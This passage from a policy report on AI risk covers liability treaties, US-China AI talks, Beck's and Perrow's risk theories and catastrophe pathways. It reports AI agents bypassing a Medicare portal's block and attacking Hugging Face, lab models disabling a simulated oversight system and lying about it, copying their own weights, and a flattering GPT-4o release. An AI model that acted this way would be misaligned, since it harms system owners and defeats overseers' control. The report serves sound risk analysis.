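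Channeling is also harder to apply to AI, because several companies may control parts of the same system. A developer held liable could often afford the cost, but it may have no control over what others do with weights they have downloaded. Making the company that runs the model liable would match control more closely, though it might be a startup that couldn't pay for even a modest accident. Germany and Austria objected to channeling when countries drafted the Paris Convention, partly because it can let a negligent supplier escape liability.

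The treaties also depend on who joins. Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna systems were separate, so victims in a member country of one had no automatic claim over an accident in a member country of the other. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe in 1986, and it did not compensate the countries affected. China, which has a large nuclear industry, is still outside both. A similar treaty for AI would do little for a bank in Barbados if the developer's country stayed out.

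Minimum insurance requirements could also keep poorer countries from joining an agreement. The Vienna Convention lets members set their own liability limits, which makes joining easier but can leave victims with less compensation.

### What one or two states can control

Despite these obstacles, frontier AI is easier to control than many other risks that cross borders. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November that the capacity to weaponize AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He called this concentration extremely dangerous, but it also means that very few governments would have to act to change how companies build the most advanced models.

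The release calculation partly supports this argument. Suppose one country is home to five of the ten developers, and its rules cut each one's chance of a dangerous release from 5% to 1%. The chance of at least one such release then falls from 40% to 26%. If two countries that together have nine of the developers did the same, it would fall to 13%. Without the tenth developer it would be under 9%, so that developer would still be a serious problem.

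Governments can also act before a model exists. Training one takes thousands of scarce chips in data centers too large to hide easily. The United States already uses its control over chips against China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies can rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying China is probably "many years behind" in making its own chips.

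Bessent has a political interest in saying that the controls work. He also said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was developing its own. If China succeeds, the United States will lose much of this power. Chip controls may slow a rival, but they don't by themselves make either country's models safer.

Countries without frontier developers can influence those developers by setting conditions on access to their markets. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and allows fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on such models. A company that changes its model for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. European rules would then also protect people elsewhere.

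A country's ability to set terms for AI developers depends heavily on the size of its market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her government to buy AI systems only if they come with a switch that lets it turn them off. A developer might refuse Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but would find it much harder to give up the EU market, with about 450 million. Small countries could get better terms by negotiating together. French President Emmanuel Macron has proposed making market access conditional on agreement with the principles of the Paris Declaration. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions in a similar way, to persuade countries to join its controls on ozone-depleting chemicals.

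Market rules work best on products that companies sell. They have less effect on a model that people can download from abroad, or on an agent still in internal testing, as OpenAI's was when it got into the Medicare portal. The developer's own government is better placed to regulate that kind of testing, so the United States and China have powers that no group of customers can fully replace.

### Where the international measures stood in early December 2026

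The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Neither quoted passage defines an incident, and their wording is almost the same, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

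Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that by 11 November Bessent was saying the two countries had established the dialogue but were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place. Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, where Bessent says they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

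In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks an agent that breaks into systems in either country is a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The channel wouldn't directly help a third country such as Australia, which would need its own arrangement.

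The White House accord has advanced further, though only in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that commits companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the government met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to discuss deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

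- **By 31 December 2026,** each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline doesn't break the law. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may be reluctant to upset a client. When the companies signed the accord in September, Washington was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, foreign users would benefit too, since they use models from the same companies.

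More countries support the Paris Declaration, but it is also only a set of commitments. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed it at first, and Macron later gave the totals as 18 leaders and 11 heads of AI companies. The first signatories did not include the United States or China, and they included only two of the six companies in the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI. The declaration calls for shared methods of testing models, common classifications for incidents and rapid warnings, any of which could have shortened the delay in the Medicare case.

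A binding treaty has only been proposed. In September Balakrishnan raised the idea of a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets general principles and creates institutions but usually leaves detailed duties for later. The 1992 climate convention was one, and countries agreed on binding limits for industrialized nations only five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol. The week Balakrishnan raised the idea, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding government oversight of frontier models.

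At the end of the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wants national systems to work together without requiring the same rules everywhere. Berliner Zeitung describes the summit's result as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

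A treaty without the United States and China would mostly bind countries that use frontier models rather than build them. Those countries could still influence developers by jointly closing their markets to companies that broke the rules, but they have not agreed to do so.

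## How AI risk compares with earlier technological risks

Two sociologists tried to explain why modern technologies cause disasters that are hard to prevent and contain. One published his theory in 1984, the year a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the other in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Their theories fit AI fairly well in some respects, but critics have found weaknesses in both.

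### Beck and risks without borders

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, in *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in 2008, attributes three features to modern global risks:

- Nobody can confine them. Climate change crosses borders, nuclear waste stays dangerous for generations, and a financial crisis has such a long chain of causes that nobody can say exactly who is responsible.
- Nobody can calculate them reliably from past experience.
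- Money can't make good the harm, so prevention has to replace compensation.

If this is right, AI will harm people in countries that had no part in building it, victims will struggle to show who was at fault, and insurers will withdraw coverage. The Barbadian bank in the previous section would face the first two problems. The evidence on insurers is mixed, since some have asked to exclude AI while others have begun to cover it.

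Beck also expects a struggle over who decides what counts as a risk or as proof, and who may demand information. This is probably his most useful idea for AI, because developers largely judge the danger of their own models and hold the records of incidents such as the Medicare breach.

Beck dates the change to the late 1960s. Fressoz (2007), in *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century*, objects that people were already arguing about global technological disaster in the 1850s. He describes Eugène Huzar, a French lawyer who warned in 1857 that industry would release billions of tons of carbon dioxide and might disturb the planet within a century or two. Huzar also worried that coal mining might tilt the Earth's axis. The French press reviewed his first book widely and often favorably. He wanted scientists to prove an innovation harmless before anyone used it, and a world council to authorize the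 most dangerous projects. Recent calls for international oversight of AI therefore have a longer history than it may seem.

*From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* disputes another part of Beck's theory, his account of how risks are distributed. Beck argued that conflict over who bears risks was overshadowing the older conflict over who gets wealth. But the two conflicts often coincide, as they did in Bhopal, where many of the dead were poor people living in shacks beside the plant. Beck himself says in the 2008 lecture that the poorest are the worst affected.

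Beck's claim that global risks are incalculable fits only some AI risks. Researchers can measure how long an outage lasts or how often a model breaks into a test network. They have far less evidence for estimating the chance that AI will help someone start a pandemic. Beck thinks that when past experience can't guide people, they have to consider every possible scenario, however improbable. That gives a government with a limited budget no way to choose which scenarios to prepare for.

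### Perrow and accidents in complex systems

In *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow explains accidents by two properties of a system. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see directly. A *tightly coupled* system has no slack. Its steps have to happen in a fixed order, can't be delayed, and have few substitutes.

Perrow worries most about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually cover for an absent teacher.

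Perrow's main example of a "normal accident" is Three Mile Island in 1979, when over half the core of a reactor in Pennsylvania melted. The accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before, and staff could easily have handled any of them alone. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, even if they are rare. Where the possible damage is great enough, he wants society to redesign the system, shrink it or give it up.

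Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems could be even more prone to "normal accidents" than nuclear power, because these systems are opaque and often act too fast for a person to step in. Safeguards can make matters worse by adding parts that may fail and by encouraging people to trust the system too much. He makes an exception for uses where people still act slowly on the results. If a court uses software to assess prisoners, for example, officials have time to notice a pattern of errors.

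It makes little sense to call AI in general complex or tightly coupled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a deployment has to explain how its parts interact. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to check is loosely coupled to everything else, but the same model becomes tightly coupled if a bank lets it send payments that nobody can reverse.

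Perrow also describes a dilemma in controlling systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central decisions, because only people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local ones, because only people on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. A company that hosts an AI model can correct it everywhere at once, but it may take a nurse to notice that an answer makes no sense for a particular patient.

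The strongest criticism of Perrow's theory is that its predictions don't match accident records. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems. Yet commercial flying is very safe, and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. He ranks mining as safer, but it has a terrible record. Perrow admits that he may have inferred how complex and coupled some industries were from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

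Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow treats coupling as a fixed property of an industry, when engineers can often choose it. Air traffic is safe largely because controllers keep planes far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors. AI developers can make similar choices, such as requiring an agent to wait for approval before it deletes data.

Perrow came to think the world was less tightly coupled than he had feared. Many people expected older software to misread the year 2000 and the resulting failures to combine. Some systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. This is only partly reassuring, because organizations had spent years repairing their software beforehand, whereas the CrowdStrike failure came with no such warning.

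### Five earlier cases

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, at a plant in Bhopal run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The reaction released about 40 tons of toxic gas over the city while people slept. Some safety equipment was out of service, and most residents didn't know what the gas was or how to protect themselves. Perrow puts the death toll at 4,000 to 10,000.

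The gas stayed in one area, but the legal case reached the United States. An American court sent the victims' claims back to India, and Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million. About 570,000 people eventually received compensation, an average of roughly $820 each before interest.

MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) says that Bhopal and Chernobyl bore out Perrow's warnings, but Perrow disagrees. He thinks neither was a true normal accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes.

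The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, during a safety test. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the plant had delayed the test for many hours to keep supplying power to factories with quotas to meet, and that the late shift didn't recognize the danger. They say investigators found no specific component that had failed, which makes the accident look more "normal" than Perrow allows. The disagreement matters for AI because if Perrow is right, better management might have been enough to prevent the accident, whereas a normal accident calls for a different design.

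The Chernobyl accident killed about 30 people within months. A United Nations-backed study in 2005 estimated that the radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, and other estimates are much higher. Fallout reached much of Europe, and some British sheep farmers faced restrictions until 2012. The Soviet Union evacuated and resettled hundreds of thousands of people, but foreign victims had no effective claim under the nuclear liability conventions (see the previous section).

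Nuclear weapons are designed to cause harm. The two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. States have since relied on deterrence and on a treaty that lets inspectors check civilian nuclear material. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. They drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight splits off chlorine atoms that can each destroy thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chemists first warned of this in 1974, when CFCs had been around for about 45 years. *Living in and coping with world risk society* (Beck, 2011) uses CFCs as its prime example of a danger that arises because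 people are unaware of what they don't know.

Damage to the ozone layer put everyone on Earth at risk, whichever country had made the spray cans that contributed to it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls, with a fund to help poorer countries switch. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The ozone layer over Antarctica should recover by about 2066.

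On 27 June 2017, hackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to send out destructive software called NotPetya. It spread by itself through company networks, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and scrambled data beyond recovery. Within hours it had crippled companies that merely had an office or a supplier in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

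The American government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Several governments blamed Russian military intelligence, and the United States charged six of its officers in 2020, but none has stood trial. The victims and their insurers bore most of the cost, and the American drug company Merck spent years in court before its insurers settled.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled American home loans into securities and sold them around the world. Rating agencies considered many of these securities safe, partly because they modeled defaults in different places as mostly independent. When house prices fell across the country, the losses came all at once. Banks stopped lending to one another because they didn't know who held the bad loans.

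In April 2009 the IMF expected banks and other financial institutions to write off about $4 trillion. Governments rescued the largest banks at public expense. In *Risk Society's 'Cosmopolitan Moment'* (2008), written as this was happening, Beck mocks bankers who had believed in free markets and were suddenly demanding state support. Many of the people who lost jobs and homes had never heard of these securities.

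### The cases beside AI

The table treats nuclear weapons and reactors together, and uses the securities behind the 2008 crisis to represent finance.

| | Chemical plants | Nuclear technology | CFCs | NotPetya | Mortgage securities | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of another copy** | A new plant | A new bomb or reactor | Low, once a factory exists | Almost nothing | Low, but needs more loans | Almost nothing, plus running costs |
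| **Speed of spread** | Hours | Minutes for missiles, days for fallout | Years | Hours | Days to months | Minutes to copy, often years to become essential |
| **Scarce physical inputs** | Few | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few | None | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| **Number of producers** | Thousands | 9 states with weapons, about 30 with reactors | A few dozen companies at most | One group | Many lenders and banks | A handful at the frontier, many who adapt models |
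| **Visibility of harm** | Immediate | Blast obvious, radiation needs instruments | Needed scientific measurements | Immediate | Hidden until loans failed | Outages obvious, bias and quiet break-ins not |
| **Ability to test locally** | Good for equipment | Good for parts, not for a war | Chemistry only, not the atmosphere | Good | Poor | Good for one model, poor for many interacting |
| **Reversibility** | Deaths and lasting injuries | Contamination for decades | Recovery over decades | Systems rebuilt in weeks, some data lost | Recovery over years | Hosted models yes, downloaded weights no |
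| **Who bears the loss** | Neighbors | People near and far | Everyone, including later generations | Companies and insurers | Taxpayers, workers, homeowners | Users and outsiders, often abroad |

Nuclear technology probably offers the clearest contrast with AI. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so 500 bombs would take about 4 tons. Making plutonium requires large facilities, and its radiation can reveal it. Five hundred copies of the 140-gigabyte model described earlier would take up 70 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, therefore thinks that treaties like those for arms control may be too slow for AI.

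Makrehchi also suggests that safety incidents can now spread around the world in hours rather than years. That is true, but AI didn't cause this change. NotPetya spread in hours in 2017, and in 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. An AI agent can be much slower. Even the faster model typically needed more than 15 hours to get through the hardest British test network.

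AI may also take a long time to become essential. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, because invention, product development and adoption happen at different speeds. If so, society would have more time to prepare for failures of AI systems it comes to rely on, but not for an attack by someone who already has a capable model.

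### What AI combines

A better reason to call AI new is that it combines broad ability, autonomous action and wide use. Older technologies usually had one or two of these. Electricity is useful for almost everything and is nearly everywhere, but it doesn't act autonomously. The NotPetya malware acted without further instructions, but could do only what its programmers had specified. A skilled employee can do many kinds of work and act alone, but can't be copied and quickly put to work in a thousand places.

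The Medicare breach shows why it matters that an AI agent can combine persistence, hacking skill and the ability to act. When the portal blocked OpenAI's agent, the agent found a way around the block. A conventional program would probably have stopped with an error message. An equally persistent agent that couldn't hack would have failed, and a skilled system that only answered questions would have had no access to the portal.

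Installing Microsoft's patch closed one of NotPetya's main routes, and the software could not invent a replacement, whereas an AI agent can look for another way in. But a capable agent needs far more computing power than NotPetya did, and whoever provides the computers can switch them off.

Kroll and colleagues dispute the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety methods. They want developers to study the whole system of people, incentives and equipment, since a model can pass every benchmark and still cause an accident once someone connects it to other things. They also reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Their argument is convincing about organizations, because a company can rush a product or ignore bad news with any technology. But it doesn't show that AI adds nothing new. The Medicare agent got into a system that its developer hadn't meant to include in the test,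 so studying that test would have meant considering almost any website the agent could reach.

### Where the comparisons fail

Training a frontier AI model depends on a scarce input, advanced chips, much as building a nuclear bomb depends on plutonium. In this respect, AI is easier to control than the nuclear comparison suggests. But each additional bomb needs more plutonium, whereas once someone has published a model's weights, others can copy them without the chips used for training. They still need some chips to run the model.

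Nuclear weapons are built to destroy, while most people use AI for ordinary work. Banning a general-purpose model would take it away from doctors and programmers, whereas banning a weapon takes away little that citizens use. A nuclear bomb also kills directly, but an AI model has to act through something else, such as a computer network or a person in a laboratory, and each of those steps can fail. The death toll from nuclear weapons therefore can't serve as an estimate of the death toll from AI.

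The ozone treaty may be too hopeful a precedent for AI. A few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest could profit by selling substitutes. A US government analysis at the time estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring long-run gains of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country made cuts. The United States therefore had good reason to act alone. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI, and no cheap substitute does the same work without the risk, though a smaller, specialized model might come close for some jobs.

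Software is easier to repair than a poisoned city or a damaged atmosphere. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, while no chemical company could have recalled the gas at Bhopal. But repairing software doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and a repair has to be installed to work. Microsoft released a patch three months before the NotPetya attack, but many companies still lost their data because they hadn't installed it everywhere.

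Finance allows a kind of rescue that AI does not. A central bank can create money and lend it to a bank within hours, but it can't create working computers for a thousand hospitals or the engineers to restore them. The financial crisis is more useful as a lesson in false confidence. Investors trusted ratings based on mistaken assumptions about what would fail together, and the tests described earlier suggest that several AI models can also look more independent of one another than they are.

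### Warnings and near misses

The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls harms that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards "black swans", and counts the 2008 financial crisis among them. He thinks AI could produce more, and that developers have little reason to prevent them because most of the harm would fall on others. Kroll and colleagues say disasters are seldom so surprising. In most of the cases they study, some people knew about the danger and the organization didn't act on it.

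People can know about a danger without being able to prove that it will cause a disaster. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching because the forecast cold could make the rocket seals fail. They had no conclusive proof, and managers overruled them. At Chernobyl, the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Specialists had seen this effect at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous it was.

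Organizations can also change a test when they dislike the result. Silicon Valley Bank found in an internal stress test that rising interest rates would hurt it, and changed its model's assumptions in response. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. In a milder case, OpenAI ignored a warning when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite the doubts of some expert testers.

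People can easily overestimate how useful such warnings were. Perrow points out that investigators look for faults at the plant that had the accident, but seldom check how many safe plants had the same faults. After a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia leaked in August 1985, inspectors called it an accident waiting to happen, although it had passed a safety inspection shortly before. Huzar was right to worry about carbon dioxide, but acting on all his warnings would also have meant ending canal construction.

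Near misses are just as hard to interpret. According to Perrow, the US government counted 17 American chemical releases in 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None became a catastrophe, because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or a large population nearby. If each release had a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there was a 58% chance that at least one would, so the country was somewhat lucky to avoid one. But even if the chance was 16% per release, there was still a 5% chance that none of the 17 would become a catastrophe, so we can't rule out a much more dangerous industry from this record.

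The close calls with nuclear weapons are ambiguous in the same way. Leveson and colleagues note that one can read them as proof of good luck or of good safeguards. More years without an accidental detonation help only a little in deciding between the two. Even if the risk of one were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the roughly 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would be 44%.

Maas feared in 2018 that AI might provide few warning shots, because people might not recognize a near miss when they saw one. The incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 have provided plenty of warnings. But he was right that people might not recognize them at the time, because OpenAI found many of the incidents only by searching old records.

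### From harm to rules

The next table shows how long governments took to agree on a major legal response once the harm was clear. Which response to count is partly a matter of judgment.

| Case | Harm becomes plain | Legal response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | December 1984 | India's Environment (Protection) Act, May 1986 | 17 months |
| Chernobyl | April 1986 | Treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, September 1986 | 5 months |
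| Nuclear weapons | August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 23 years |
| Ozone depletion | May 1985, when scientists reported the Antarctic hole | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | EU sanctions law for cyberattacks, May 2019 | 23 months |
| Financial crisis | September 2008 | US Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months |

Most of these took between one and a half and two and a half years, even though the harm had already happened and was often front-page news. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning. One reason for such delays, according to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), is that politicians have little incentive to deal with a global threat that probably won't arrive while they are in office, unless voters demand it.

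The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent came at the faster end of this range, taking effect about 11 months after the surge of Grok images began. That harm was visible and easy to describe, and few legitimate businesses wanted to defend it. Rules for AI agents that break into other systems will be harder to write, because the same skill is useful for finding and repairing security flaws.

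How quickly governments agree on a rule is also a poor measure of how much the rule does. They agreed on the nuclear notification treaty in five months partly because it only requires a country to warn others after an accident, and it did not make any reactor safer. The incident channel that the United States and China are setting up for AI is a similar arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took far longer and required much more, since most of its members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons.

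The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out altogether. Air measurements also helped them check whether countries complied. In 2018, scientists taking these measurements reported that someone was making a banned CFC again. Other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. An AI treaty would have to rely more on inspections and company reports, because secretly training or copying a dangerous model leaves no trace in the air.

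## Whether these effects could add up to a catastrophe

None of the AI incidents described so far killed anything like a million people. The argument that a future incident could do so relies on chains of events in which people have observed only some of the steps. The catastrophe could be sudden, caused by a single event such as a pandemic, or gradual, with many smaller harms weakening institutions until a society can no longer recover.

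Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. She applies both to existential risk, but a sudden event could kill millions and leave the survivors able to rebuild. The accumulative hypothesis is harder to prove because it depends largely on the claim that nobody could reverse the decline.

### Four ways a sudden catastrophe could happen

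*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets out several of these chains step by step, without giving probabilities. The table below covers four possible events, each of which requires every step in its row to happen.

| Event | Steps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Someone wants to start one; AI gives them help they need; they make and release a pathogen that spreads; health services can't contain it | Pandemics can kill millions; the effect of AI help on real laboratory work is uncertain |
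| Attack on infrastructure | An attacker or agent gets into systems that many services share; the services stop; backups fail too; the stoppage lasts | Break-ins and shared outages have happened, but not a long, deadly stoppage caused by AI |
| Military escalation | Leaders rely on AI for warnings or advice; it is wrong or leaves them little time; they act before checking; the other side retaliates | False alarms have happened without AI; the rest is conjecture |
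| Loss of control | An AI system is able to escape control, tends to do so and has the access it needs; people can't stop it | Partial evidence for the first three steps, none for the last |

Chin compares a biological attack to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had advanced equipment and knew how to grow and dry the spores. AI might give more people that kind of knowledge. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so easier access to it would lead to more attacks like this one but not to a pandemic. A pandemic requires a pathogen that spreads between people, and the randomized trial described earlier found no clear sign that models from mid-2025 helped beginners with the laboratory work.

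Chin's example of a cyberattack is Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. It showed that code can destroy machinery, but only at one site, and after its makers had studied the equipment closely. A catastrophic attack would have to do lasting damage at many sites with different equipment. The cloud outages of 2025 affected far more organizations than Stuxnet, but they ended within a day because nothing physical was broken.

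An AI system could contribute to military escalation without being able to launch weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm. An AI adviser that shortened the time for such a decision could be dangerous even if it were usually correct. Chin also describes a less direct path, in which a race to build AI raises tension between rival countries until an unrelated incident starts a war. It would be hard to tell afterwards how far AI was to blame for that war.

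### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that breaks into a website but stops when its developer switches it off doesn't meet this definition. They think loss of control would require three conditions at the same time.

The system would need enough *capability* to hide its actions, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down. It would also need a *propensity* to use those abilities against people's wishes. Somebody might instruct it to, or training might have given it a goal nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. People would also have to deploy the system in an *environment* where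 it could do serious damage, for example by letting it run code on the computers that manage a power grid.

Laboratory tests have produced crude versions of some of this behavior. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. A model has also copied files to a new server after researchers told it the files were its own weights. But models couldn't reliably get past the identity checks required to rent the computing power they would need to keep running on their own.

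In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Experts disagreed widely about future systems. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others thought AI would never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time.

Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for several days, which weakens the argument that agents can't sustain a long effort. Because the attack happened on a real company's network, it is also better evidence of propensity than a laboratory test. But it is poor evidence about survival, because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers and the company contained them after identifying them.

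People who expect a sudden AI takeover seldom describe the physical steps, so Chin has to borrow a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent system kills people with bioweapons and drones. The historical comparison is the Chilean coup of 1973, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government. But an AI system would first have to get the equivalent of the soldiers and weapons that the Chilean generals already had.

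### Two versions of the gradual route

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that moderate harms from AI build up and interact, weakening society until it permanently collapses after a shock it would otherwise have survived.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI causes many moderate harms, such as fraud, false information and intrusive surveillance | Good for several of them |
| The harms make one another worse | Plausible, with few measurements |
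| Damage builds up faster than people repair it | Little for any whole society |
| A shock hits the weakened society | Shocks such as recessions, epidemics and wars are common |
| The society never recovers | None from AI |

Whether these harms add up to a catastrophe depends partly on how quickly a country repairs the damage. Suppose that each year AI adds 2 units of damage to a country's institutions and the country repairs 20% of the accumulated damage. The damage levels off at 2/0.2, or 10 units, even if the harms continue indefinitely. If the repair rate falls to 10%, the damage levels off at 20 units. A country that would collapse at 15 units would therefore collapse only at the lower repair rate, although the yearly harm is the same. Harms that weaken courts, newspapers or elections are especially worrying because people use these to repair other kinds of damage.

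The numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones. Kasirzadeh leaves finding the critical thresholds to later work, so a government can't yet use her hypothesis to judge how close it is to one. The hypothesis may be most useful for connecting two groups of researchers who have often worked separately. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said the harms that concern AI ethicists were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, enough of those harms together could become existential.

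*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different process, which could happen without a shock or a collapse. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI could do most of this work more cheaply, organizations that replaced people would outcompete those that didn't. Governments could then raise their money from AI companies and police their citizens with machines, and ordinary people would lose most of their bargaining power. The loss would be permanent because people would no longer have the means to change the arrangement.

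The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and total employment, but several other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial precedent for the political step, since many of them depend little on taxes and give their citizens little say in government. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found any.

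The hardest question for both versions is whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual paper from October 2026, doesn't count delegation to AI as disempowerment as long as people can still challenge decisions and replace the system. It also notes that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will. Chin compares gradual loss of control with the flash crash of 2010. The comparison fits the slow growth of dependence, because traders took years to automate their markets, but it doesn't fit a permanent loss, because prices recovered most of their loss within the hour.

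### Why separate risks don't simply add or multiply

A government that has estimated ten AI risks may want one overall figure. Expected losses are the easiest to combine. If one risk has an expected loss of $2 billion and another $3 billion, the total is $5 billion even if both have the same cause, provided nobody counts the same loss twice. But the estimates can still be wrong if each risk was assessed in isolation. A cyberattack that would cost hospitals $3 billion in an ordinary year could cost far more during a pandemic.

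Probabilities can't be added in the same way. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each add up to 180%, which can't be a probability. The sum means that 1.8 of them will happen on average. The chance that at least one happens depends on how much their causes overlap.

| Eighteen risks, 10% each | Independent | Partly shared cause | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number that happen | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
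| Chance of at least one | 85% | 64% | 10% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 500,000 | 6% | 10% |

The middle column assumes a one-in-ten chance of some bad condition, such as a race in which developers drop their safeguards. If that condition holds, each risk has a 55% chance of happening, compared with 5% otherwise. As with the 1,000 institutions that relied on one system, a shared cause makes it less likely that at least one thing goes wrong but far more likely that many things go wrong together.

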